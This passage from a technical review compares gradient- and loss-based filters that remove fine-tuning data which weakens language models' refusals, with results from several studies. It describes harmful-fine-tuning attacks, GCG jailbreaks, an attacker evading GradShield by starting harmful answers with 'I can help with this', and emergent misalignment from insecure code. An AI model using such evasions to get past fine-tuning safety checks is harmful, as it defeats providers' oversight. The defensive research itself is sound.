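In Bach and colleagues' four-task experiment, average task accuracy was at least as high with the filter as with all the data. But that average covers three tasks at every stage of training, so forgetting less of the old tasks can offset learning a new one badly. The next table gives accuracy on each task immediately after the model trained on it.

| Model and task | All examples | Random fifth | Moderate gradients |
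| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.6% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 59.4% | 58.3% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, SQuAD v2 | 52.9% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 67.1% | 64.4% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedMCQA | 61.1% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD v2 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 23.4% | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 60.1% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
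| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SQuAD v2 | 70.4% | 74.2% | 70.2% |

The filter lowered Qwen3-4B's scores by 6.7 points in mathematics and 4.3 in medicine. With the filter, the other two models did slightly better in mathematics and worse in medicine. Reading comprehension improved on both Qwen models, but those results varied between runs, with standard deviations above 5 points.

Medicine is the only task on which the filter did worse with all three models, and the loss is larger than it looks. The models could already answer more than half of the medical questions before they trained on any, so the fairer measure is how much the training added:

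| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Moderate gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.9 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.8 |

With the filter, Qwen3-4B learned almost nothing from the medical data. Training on a random fifth of the data gave most of the possible gain, so the shortfall comes from which examples the filter kept, not how many. The differences on LLaMA-3.1 are too small to mean much. Multiple-choice answers are probably all about equally short, so length is unlikely to explain what the filter removed here. The filter may instead have removed the questions that the model got wrong, which are the ones it had most to learn from. Bach and colleagues don't break accuracy down by medical subject, so we can't tell whether rare topics suffered most.

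In return, the models trained on filtered data forgot less, at least for a while. After the medical training, the filtered-data version of Qwen3-4B still scored 67.4% in mathematics, compared with 44.1% for the version trained on all the data. After the reading comprehension training, the scores were 61.8% and 40.4%. The filtered-data version of Qwen2.5 was ahead by 10.6 points after the medical training, but by only 0.9 at the end. For LLaMA-3.1, the filtered-data version was ahead by 3.6 points and then fell 3.9 behind.

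A model that learns little medicine is also less likely to forget its mathematics, so the weak learning and the good retention may have the same cause. But this trade-off is avoidable. O-LoRA, which keeps each task's updates in separate directions, scored 59.1% in medicine on Qwen3-4B at the same stage and still scored 68.2% in mathematics. By the end, its mathematics score had dropped to 52.9%, below the filter's.

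### When improbable tokens are worth learning

Whether a model loses anything by ignoring improbable text depends on how much it already knows, according to Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They fine-tuned models with the family of losses

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target token. The gradient on that token's logit has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $f_\alpha$ becomes the standard loss, $-\log p$, which pushes hardest on the least probable tokens. At $\alpha=1$ it becomes $1-p$, which nearly ignores them. Li and colleagues also tried the standard loss without any token whose probability was below 0.2. That is a loss filter with a threshold of 1.61, applied to tokens instead of whole examples.

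The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning with the standard loss and with $1-p$. The second column shows the average probability the model gave the target tokens before fine-tuning, where Li and colleagues report it.

| Task and model | Probability before | Standard loss | $1-p$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | | 74.7% | 77.8% |
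| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Seven low-resource languages, LLaMA-3.1-8B | | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, $1-p$ beat the standard loss on all four models tested. The token filter did about as well as $1-p$, and scored slightly higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 38.2%. On a smaller mathematics model, most of the standard loss's disadvantage came from the least probable tenth of tokens. A model trained on a lot of mathematics can already predict most of a worked solution, so the tokens it assigns low probability often just reflect one author's wording.

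The puzzles consist of words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, which the models had hardly seen before. Nearly every target token was improbable, so a loss that ignores improbable tokens left the models almost nothing to learn from. The seven low-resource languages, which include Telugu, Yoruba and Zulu, are a more practical case. The standard loss did better in all of them on both models tested. In Telugu, LLaMA-3.1 scored 5.0% before fine-tuning, 13.3% after training with the standard loss, and only 2.5% after training with $1-p$. Li and colleagues tried the token filter only in mathematics, so they didn't test it where their theory predicts it would fail.

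Errors in the training data changed which loss worked better. When trained on correct answers to a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% with the standard loss and 86.2% with $1-p$. When Li and colleagues corrupted some of the training answers, it scored 27.2% with the standard loss and 85.0% with $1-p$. This matches the results of small-loss selection on images. However, they describe the corruption only as small, and it is odd that a small amount would lower the standard-loss score almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

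The results also depend on model size. On one mixture of general instructions, a judge preferred the answers of the model trained with $1-p$ in 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. Filtering out text to which models assign low probability should therefore harm more capable models less, as long as the task resembles something they have already learned.

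These experiments measured accuracy, not refusals, and they reduced the weight of single tokens, which is gentler than dropping whole examples. Even this can remove important information. From the pharmacy's note on a rare drug interaction, the model might still learn the connecting words but miss the names of the two drugs. Before training, a developer can check the average probability the model assigns to the target tokens. If it is close to 0.8, as in mathematics, ignoring the improbable tokens will probably do little harm, but if it is close to zero, ignoring them discards most of what the model could learn from the data.

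### Languages and dialects

The Dolly audit is too narrow to support Bach and colleagues' conclusion that their filter raises "no fairness concern". They reason that the filter targets the format of an answer, not its content or the people it concerns, but the audit recorded task type, answer length, loss and gradient norm, and did not record language, dialect or topic. Databricks employees wrote Dolly, so it probably contains little variation in dialect. The Telugu and Yoruba results are also a reason for concern, because a model that is poor at a language assigns low probability to correct sentences in it.

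There is more evidence from pre-training, because developers have long filtered web text by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. One filter that *AboutMe* (2024) examines scores pages with a simple model that was trained on Wikipedia and predicts each word from the previous four. Text unlike Wikipedia gets a high perplexity, and developers who set a cutoff discard it.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, their terms for the two varieties. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. The 16 filters include perplexity scorers, trained classifiers and ratings by language models, so the result isn't specific to filtering by loss. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as the standard, so that choice didn't guarantee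 a bias.

The main weakness of the study by Deas and colleagues is that it identified the dialect with a classifier built for Twitter posts. When annotators who speak African American Language checked texts from another web collection, they found features of the dialect in only 23.0% of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. If the texts in the main test were similar, some of the filters' apparent bias came from removing junk.

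A fine-tuning filter uses the aligned model itself, which was trained on far more varied text than Wikipedia, so it may be less biased than an old perplexity filter. A developer could easily test this by writing the same answers in several languages or dialects and comparing how often the filter removes each version.

### Refusals and safety demonstrations

Developers add refusals to fine-tuning data to protect the model's safety, but a magnitude filter will remove them if they have a high loss. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) measured the loss and gradient norm of four kinds of response to the same harmful prompts.

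| Target response | Loss | Gradient norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 |
| Stock refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 |
| Safe response written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 |

The stock refusal had eight times the gradient norm of a safe response written for the prompt, and it was almost as improbable as an unrelated sentence. A magnitude filter would very likely drop it. But the test used only four prompts and took gradients only from the model's output layer. Zhang and colleagues also say they can't separate the effects of length and wording.

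More importantly, they used the pre-trained version of Llama-3-8B, which had no refusal training. An aligned model assigns a high probability to refusing harmful requests, usually in its habitual wording. Zhang and colleagues found that half of the aligned version's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". The aligned version should have a low loss on refusals with that opening, but it could still have a high loss on refusals that begin differently.

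None of these studies measured how many refusals a magnitude filter removes when an aligned model does the scoring. The Dolly audit has no category for refusals, and Guan and colleagues deleted them from Dolly and Alpaca before scoring. The risk that these filters remove refusals is therefore an inference, and the inference is strongest for safety examples that teach something new. A model that complies with some kind of harmful request gives a low probability to refusing it, so the example that would correct the behaviour has a high loss. The filter of Bach and colleagues might also remove refusals that the model has already learned, because its first step drops examples with unusually low losses.

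Losing stock refusals may matter little if better safety examples remain. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 9,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones with safe answers, then on 10,000 more harmless examples. When the safe answers were stock refusals, the share of harmful responses was 41.9% after the first stage and 79.8% after the second. When they explained why each request was harmful, the shares were 35.1% and 60.6%. Across their experiments, safety answers to which the original model assigned higher probability tended to survive further training better, though the correlation was weak (0.28) when they pooled all the models and methods. A magnitude filter would tend to keep these answers. A developer who adds safety examples on purpose can also exempt them from the filter.

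## Whether a gradient's size or its direction predicts harm

A magnitude filter flags examples with large gradients, whatever their direction. Critics of this approach argue that an example is harmful only if training on it makes unsafe answers more likely, and that this depends on the gradient's direction. Direction filters therefore compare each example's gradient with a reference, such as the gradient of a known unsafe answer.

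### The first-order estimate

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ takes one step of plain gradient descent on example $i$, so that its new weights are $\theta'=\theta-\eta g_i$. Close to $\theta$, the loss of an unsafe response $u$ changes almost in a straight line as the weights change:

$$L_u(\theta')\approx L_u(\theta)+g_u\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Putting the training step into this formula gives

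$$L_u(\theta')-L_u(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_u\cdot g_i=-\eta\,\|g_u\|\,\|g_i\|\cos\phi.$$

When the loss of the unsafe response falls, the model has become more likely to give it. The table shows this fall per unit of learning rate for three invented examples, with $\|g_u\|$ set to 1.

| Gradient norm | Cosine with the unsafe response | Fall in the unsafe response's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
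| 1.35 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 16 | −0.04 | −0.64 |

A magnitude filter would drop the first example and keep the one with the small gradient, which does two and a half times as much harm. It would also drop the third example, which makes the unsafe response less likely.

The two norms are realistic because they are close to the averages for the highest and lowest groups in the Dolly audit. The cosine of 0.3 is high compared with the average cosines with harmful answers reported in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), which were 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school mathematics problems and about −0.04 for random instructions. An example with a norm of 1.35 needs a cosine above 0.12 to do more harm than the first example in the table. The algebra therefore doesn't show whether size or direction matters more in practice. That depends on how much cosines vary between examples compared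 with norms, which differed by a factor of 12 between the Dolly groups.

### Harmful and safe reference answers

He and colleagues wanted to find the harmless-looking examples that damage a model most. They took ten harmful requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and with a safe one. They then averaged the gradients of the harmful answers to get $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$, and those of the safe answers to get $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$. Each training example received the score

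$$s_i=\hat g_i\cdot\bar g_{\text{harm}}-\hat g_i\cdot\bar g_{\text{safe}}=\hat g_i\cdot(\bar g_{\text{harm}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the example's gradient scaled to a length of 1. They scaled the gradients because the raw ones favoured short answers. They also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether a model is complying or refusing.

This ranking doesn't use gradient size, yet its highest-scoring examples were very damaging. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 examples from Alpaca, the model's attack success rate (ASR) on 520 harmful requests rose from 0% to 66.5%. It rose to 13.0% after training on 100 random examples and to 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones.

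The safe answers were essential. The next table gives the ASR after training on either the top 100 or the bottom 100 examples in each ranking.

| Data and reference answers | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca, harmful and safe answers | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly, harmful and safe answers | 53.3% | 17.5% |

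Ranking examples by their similarity to harmful answers alone was useless on Alpaca and backwards on Dolly. He et al. suspect that this similarity also picks up other factors. These probably include whatever a harmful answer shares with a refusal of the same request, such as topic and language. Subtracting one average from the other removes much of what they share and leaves the difference between complying and refusing.

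Even the better ranking has flaws. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones, which raised the ASR to only 8.2%, although the results varied widely between runs. The random Alpaca examples also fit the theory poorly. Their average cosine with harmful answers was negative, so a single step on them should make such answers less likely, but training on 100 of them still weakened the model's refusals.

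The highest-ranked examples were often lists or calculations. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers of 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, the ASR after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The rewriting changed the answers' format but not their subjects, so this is good evidence that format can cause damage. The result also agrees with part of what Bach and colleagues believe about large gradients, though their filter removes terse answers, which are a different format from lists.

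The test most relevant to filtering used school mathematics problems. Training on 100 random problems raised the attack success rate to 41.0%, while training on the 100 lowest-ranked raised it to only 19.4%. Accuracy on new problems rose from 18.4% before training to 21.0% with the random problems and 19.2% with the lowest-ranked ones. That 1.8-point difference is nine of the 500 test questions, too few to show whether the model also learned less from the safer problems.

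### A score and a threshold

*GradShield* (May 2026) replaces the reference answers with a simpler test of refusal. Aligned models usually begin a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", and compromised ones often begin with "Sure". The method gives the model a harmful request and takes the difference between the logits of those two words as the first word of its answer:

$$S=z_{\text{I}}-z_{\text{Sure}}.$$

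An example's score is $g_i\cdot\nabla S$. Training moves the weights against $g_i$, so a positive score means that a step on the example lowers $S$, which makes "Sure" more likely relative to "I". Because the score is a dot product, a longer gradient can have a larger score than a shorter one at the same angle to $\nabla S$.

One harmful request is enough to compute GradShield's score for a training example. Across 500 examples, the score from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average score from nine others. The researchers also tested whether an attacker could defeat the score by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this". Training on such answers without a defence produced an attack success rate of 100%, which GradShield reduced to 7%.

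A provider also has to decide how high a score is too high, which will differ from one customer's file to the next. GradShield sets the threshold by trial:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole file and test its safety. If it passes, release it.
2. If it fails, score every example with the original model.
3. Fit two descriptions to the scores, a single bell curve and a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, put the threshold between its two groups. Otherwise, put it two standard deviations above the mean.
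4. Fine-tune the original model again on the examples below the threshold, then test its safety and its performance on the task.
5. Lower the threshold if the model is still unsafe, or raise it if the model has become too weak at the task, and try again.

When the distribution is a single bell curve, the first attempt removes only about 2.3% of the examples. Bach and colleagues' filter discards 80% of every batch, whether or not the data is harmful.

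The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples of summarising a conversation, plus 100 examples chosen to do harm. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answered without a standard refusal phrase.

| Added examples | No defence | OpenAI's moderation tool | Llama Guard | GradShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions with full answers | 98% | 75% | 7% | 1% |
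| Toxic conversations | 16% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 75% | 29% | 53% | 1% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for measuring an example's effect on the model, because those examples contain no harmful text. GradShield didn't reduce performance on the summaries. Against the toxic conversations, however, adding 100 safety examples to the training data worked better than GradShield, bringing the ASR down to 0%.

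The trial-and-error threshold matters when much of the file is harmful. With half the examples harmful, the attack success rate was 26% after the first attempt and 1% after the second. With 90% harmful, the rates were 95% and 25%. Scoring takes about as long as one pass over the data, and each further attempt requires another fine-tuning run.

All of these tests included examples that the researchers had added to break the model's safety. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary data like Dolly, where the damage is smaller and there may be no separate group of harmful examples. GradShield also leaves a file unchanged if the resulting model passes the safety test, so it permits drift up to the limit the provider has set.

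### Filtering a million examples

A full gradient has one entry per weight, far too many to store for every example in a large collection. *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) presents a cheaper method called SimpleLoRIF. It uses only the last four blocks of the network, so the backward pass can stop early. For each layer in those blocks, it compresses the gradient with random projections into a table of 32 by 32 numbers, then approximates that table by the product of two vectors, $uv^\top$. This cuts the storage per layer from 1,024 numbers to 64. The dot product of two gradients becomes

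$$\sum_{\text{layers}}(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v'),$$

which the method can compute without rebuilding either gradient.

The researchers applied it to Tulu 3, a widely used collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Processing them all with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The researchers grouped 43,469 unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset into clusters and compared each training example with the most similar cluster. They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 with the highest similarity and named the remainder SafeTulu.

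To test the result, the researchers fine-tuned several models and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
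| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a content judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The content judge was a language model that graded each example for safety. Filtering with it made almost no difference on the three smaller models, probably because Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text. SafeTulu did better on all four models, including models from different families than the one that computed the gradients. It also had the lowest ASR against an attack that builds from innocent questions to a harmful one over several turns, though the gains there were smaller, at 3 to 7 points. Scores for mathematics, programming, medicine and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those from the full data.

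In Bach and colleagues' experiments, part of the benefit came from training on less data. That can't explain SafeTulu's advantage, because removing a random fifth of Tulu 3 didn't reliably help.

The improvement is moderate and disappears when the filter removes too much data. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 5% of the data lowered the ASR from 38.0% to 35.0%, removing 10% lowered it to 33.7%, and removing 20% lowered it to 30.3%, but removing 40% raised it to 39.0%. According to the paper, a filter that goes too far starts to delete examples that support safety.

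### What SafeTulu left out

The shares that the filter removed from different parts of Tulu 3 fit this explanation.

| Part of Tulu 3 | Removed by SimpleLoRIF | Removed by the content judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuardMix (safety data) | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety data) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| No Robots (general instructions) | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| OpenMath (school mathematics) | 19.4% | 15.6% |
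| PersonaMath (word problems) | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| NuminaMath (harder mathematics) | 7.9% | 15.4% |

The direction filter removed about 40% of two collections that developers include to make models safer, twice its overall rate. One of the removed examples is a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Direction filters, like magnitude filters, can therefore delete refusals.

The choice of reference may be responsible. SimpleLoRIF compares examples with unsafe responses without subtracting the safe ones, so a refusal could look similar to an unsafe response about the same crime. He and colleagues got a bad ranking when they used only harmful answers. Yet SafeTulu beat a version of their score that did subtract safe answers. That version averaged the gradients of many different harms into one direction, while SimpleLoRIF kept them in separate clusters. Either difference could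 explain the result, and a test with clusters of both safe and unsafe responses would help show which one does.

The researchers also found that error messages from failed Python programs appeared 1.71 times as often in NuminaMath's removed examples as in its kept ones. In another collection, simple requests to write a Python function were 1.74 times as common among the removed examples, while calculus problems were about half as common. They suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers may teach a general habit of compliance. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven largest parts of Tulu 3.

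*Follow the Gradient* calls these patterns "suggestive rather than established". Nobody has removed only the failed programs and measured whether the ASR falls. Some patterns may also reflect the reference set more than any danger in the data. In two multilingual collections, for example, the filter removed English text more often than text in other languages. The SafeRLHF responses are in English, so English examples may have resembled them only because they share a language.

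### Removing tokens instead of examples

All of these filters keep or drop whole examples, so they lose the useful parts along with the harmful ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, propose a method called TOSS that ignores single tokens and trains on the rest. They train two reference models, one on harmful answers and one on good answers of the kind the customer wants. Each token $t$ gets the score

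$$s_t=\log p_{\text{harmful}}(t)-\log p_{\text{useful}}(t),$$

which is the token's loss under the useful model minus its loss under the harmful one. TOSS then masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in the whole dataset, so that they have no effect on training.

Suppose the harmful model gives the word "Sure" a probability of 0.5 and the useful model gives it 0.05. The word's score is 2.3, which makes it a candidate for masking. If both models give the name of a rare drug a probability of 0.001, the name's score is zero, even though its loss is high. For rare examples, the main advantage of this score over a loss filter is that it doesn't flag tokens that are improbable for reasons unrelated to harm.

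TOSS computes no gradients for its scores, but it measures nearly the same thing as a direction filter. Suppose that brief training on harmful answers moves the weights by $-\eta G_h$, where $G_h$ is the sum of the gradients along the way, and that training on useful answers moves them by $-\eta G_u$. By the first-order estimate, the first lowers the token's loss by about $\eta\,g_t\cdot G_h$ and the second by about $\eta\,g_t\cdot G_u$. The score is the difference between the two,

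$$s_t\approx\eta\,g_t\cdot(G_h-G_u),$$

which has the same form as the score of He and colleagues. The approximation gets worse the longer the reference models train.

Before designing the method, Li and colleagues examined where in an answer fine-tuning does its damage. Fine-tuned models moved furthest toward the harmful model in the first few tokens, but some later tokens also shifted strongly. Masking the first five tokens of every answer improved safety somewhat but made the model less useful.

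TOSS was tested on a mix of 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the full mix, and the table shows the share of comparisons that each method won on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | Ordinary requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens masked | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| SEAL (drops whole examples) | 68.8% | 57.4% |
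| TOSS | 87.5% | 68.4% |

A win rate of 87.5% means that the judge preferred the model's answers in 87.5% of the comparisons on harmful requests. It doesn't measure how often the model refused, so these figures can't be compared with an ASR. Masking random tokens won 65.0% of the comparisons on harmful requests, so 65.0% is a fairer baseline than 50%. TOSS still did far better, and it also improved the answers to ordinary requests.

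When Li and colleagues averaged the same scores over each example and dropped whole examples, the results were substantially worse. Only the unit of removal changed, so this is direct evidence for removing tokens rather than whole examples. The method also needed both reference models. Using only the harmful model improved safety but made the trained model much less useful, and using only the useful model didn't improve safety.

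The test favoured the method in one way. The harmful reference model was trained on part of Anthropic's red-teaming data, conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model, and the 22,000 harmful training examples also came from Anthropic red-teaming data. A provider wouldn't normally have a sample so similar to the harmful examples in a customer's file.

### Size as a stand-in for direction

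Magnitude filters still have the advantage of needing no examples of harm. SimpleLoRIF used 43,469 unsafe responses, and TOSS needs a model trained on harmful data. The advantage over GradShield is smaller because GradShield needs only one harmful request to compute its scores, although setting its threshold requires a full safety test.

A better defence is that size might predict direction. Bach and colleagues tested this by comparing gradients with the direction from the aligned model's weights back to the pre-trained ones,

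$$r=\theta_{\text{pre-trained}}-\theta_{\text{aligned}}.$$

In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the cosines over all the weights were about 0.006. The researchers therefore used only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. For 500 random examples from Dolly, they calculated the correlation between the norm of an example's gradient and that gradient's cosine with $r$.

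| Part of the network | Qwen2.5 | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest attention component, last layer | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Feed-forward part, last layer | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Whole last layer | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Middle layers | 0.06 | 0.03 |

In their main results, Bach and colleagues report correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 between gradient size and the cosine, which they call modest. Size therefore accounts for about 3% to 17% of the variation in the cosine. In the feed-forward part of LLaMA-3.1's last layer, the average cosine was 0.104 for examples with large gradients and 0.102 for those with moderate ones. Across that model's whole last layer, the relationship disappears.

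The sign is also a problem. The paper defines $g$ as the gradient of the loss, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. A positive cosine between $g$ and $r$ would therefore mean that a training step moves the model away from its pre-trained weights, whereas the argument depends on movement toward them. The result supports the argument only if the researchers used the negative gradient and left this out of their definition. Even a model that does move back toward its pre-trained weights would not necessarily become more willing to answer harmful requests, so $r$ is at best a rough substitute for a harmful direction.

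The evidence that gradient size predicts harm is stronger when it comes from outcomes. Bach and colleagues, using Dolly, and Guan and colleagues, using a ranking corrected for length, both found that examples with large gradients do unusual damage. So size does help predict harm, at least in ordinary instruction data, though this test of direction doesn't explain why.

A direct comparison is missing. The papers on GradShield, SafeTulu and TOSS didn't test a magnitude filter, and Bach and colleagues didn't test a direction filter. An informative experiment would rank the examples in one dataset by gradient norm, by cosine and by the product of the two, remove the same number of examples under each ranking, and compare the resulting attack success rates.

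### The clipping test

If large gradients do harm only because they produce large updates, shrinking the updates should help as much as removing the examples. Bach and colleagues tested this by clipping gradients to three different maximum norms.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| Clipping at 1.0 (standard training) | 36.7% |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 31.2% |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 32.4% |
| Moderate gradients only | 10.2% |

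They conclude that the problem comes from which examples the model trains on, not from the size of the gradients itself. That may be right, but the test only weakly supports it.

The paper doesn't specify whether clipping was applied to each example's gradient or to the average over each batch. Training software normally clips the average, and "gradient norm clipping" usually refers to that. Clipping the average multiplies every example's contribution by the same factor, so an example whose gradient is eight times as long as another's in the same batch still contributes eight times as much.

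The other reason is the optimiser. The experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Leaving out some corrections, the change in a weight is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If clipping makes every gradient five times smaller, $m$ becomes five times smaller and $v$ becomes 25 times smaller. The square root of $v$ is then also five times smaller, and the step stays the same.

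With Adam, clipping at 0.5 and at 0.1 should produce almost identical models if nearly every batch exceeds both limits. The two rates, 31.2% and 32.4%, are consistent with this. Clipping still reduces the influence of unusual batches relative to the others, but it doesn't reliably shorten the steps. The standard training in the first row also included clipping, so the experiment has no unclipped baseline.

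A stronger test would clip each example's gradient separately before averaging, as differentially private training does. This would keep every example but remove the extra influence of those with large gradients. If the ASR then fell to around 10%, gradient size would be causing the harm. If it stayed above 30%, large gradients would only mark examples that do harm in some other way, most likely through their direction. Bach and colleagues favour the second explanation, under which their own filter relies on a marker that may not work on data unlike Dolly.

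### Harms outside the reference set

A direction filter can miss any harm that its reference doesn't represent. References do generalise to some extent. He and colleagues used ten requests about illegal activities to find examples that weakened refusals of many kinds. But the highest-ranked Alpaca examples raised the ASR to 66.5% with that reference and to only 40.2% with ten requests about hate speech. The kinds of examples selected also differed: 45 of the top 100 asked for a list when the reference was illegal activities, while 32 were calculations or unit conversions when it was hate speech.

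Those references all concern refusal, but a model can become dangerous in other ways. GradShield checks only how the model begins its answer to a harmful request, so it has no obvious way to detect training data that teach a model to flatter its users. *Follow the Gradient* tested only general safety, with a single set of unsafe responses, and lists both as limitations.

The same paper contains a harder test. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers compared the gradients of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code with the gradients of harmful answers from models with emergent misalignment. The table gives the AUC for telling insecure code from secure code by gradient similarity, where guessing scores 0.5.

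| Model computing the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The Mistral model's gradients separated the two kinds of code well after the damage, but they did slightly worse than guessing before it, when a filter would have to work to protect the model. A developer could still use the damaged model to find the examples responsible and retrain the original model without them, but only after noticing that the model had changed.

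The wrong paracetamol dose in the pharmacy's file is a simpler example of the same limit. It could kill someone, but the question is harmless and the answer looks like any other dose. There is no particular reason to expect its gradient to resemble those of answers about forgery or hate speech. A direction filter would probably keep it, while a magnitude filter might remove it because its loss is high.

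## Whether removing examples is enough to keep a model safe

All of these filters are based on the premise that a small part of the data causes most of the damage and that a model can train safely on the rest. *Follow the Gradient* explicitly adopts this premise and treats safety as a problem of finding and removing the examples responsible. But if the remaining examples also weaken refusals, a filter can reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

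### Training on the least conflicting examples

Guo and colleagues tested the premise by training on the examples that should do the least harm. They ranked Alpaca examples by how strongly each one's gradient appeared to conflict with safety, fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that conflicted least, and compared the result with a model trained on 100 random examples. They used full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in the model, and made five passes in batches of 20, for a total of only 25 weight updates.

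They used three versions of the model: the one Meta released, and two that they had given extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on 10,000. Before fine-tuning, the released version had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2% on HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, and the other two had an ASR of 0%.

The first ranking compares the direction of each example's gradient with that of gradients from harmful answers, as He and colleagues did. The second uses Guan and colleagues' method, which scores each example by the size of its gradient, corrected for answer length.

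| Ranking | Model version | ASR, 100 least conflicting | ASR, 100 random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By direction | Released | 52.7% | 76.2% |
| By direction | 256 extra refusals | 54.2% | 83.0% |
| By direction | 10,000 extra refusals | 54.6% | 63.4% |
| By corrected size | Released | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| By corrected size | 256 extra refusals | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| By corrected size | 10,000 extra refusals | 70.6% | 63.4% |

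Choosing the least conflicting examples lowered the ASR by about 9 to 29 points in five of the six comparisons and raised it by 7 points in the other. Selection didn't prevent the collapse, since even in the best case the model answered more than half of the harmful requests. The collapse also occurred with another dataset and another model. Fine-tuning on 100 Dolly examples, or using Qwen2.5-7B instead, gave ASRs between 64% and 80%.

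A better ranking might have found safer examples. The direction ranking used only harmful answers as its reference, and the ranking by He and colleagues worked on Alpaca only when they also subtracted the gradients of safe answers.

The training was also unusually destructive. One run on 100 Alpaca examples lowered the released model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. In the experiments of Guan and colleagues and of He and colleagues, 100 random Alpaca examples did far less damage. Choosing better examples can't help much if the training settings are such that almost any 100 examples can break the model.

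### Refusal as a late step

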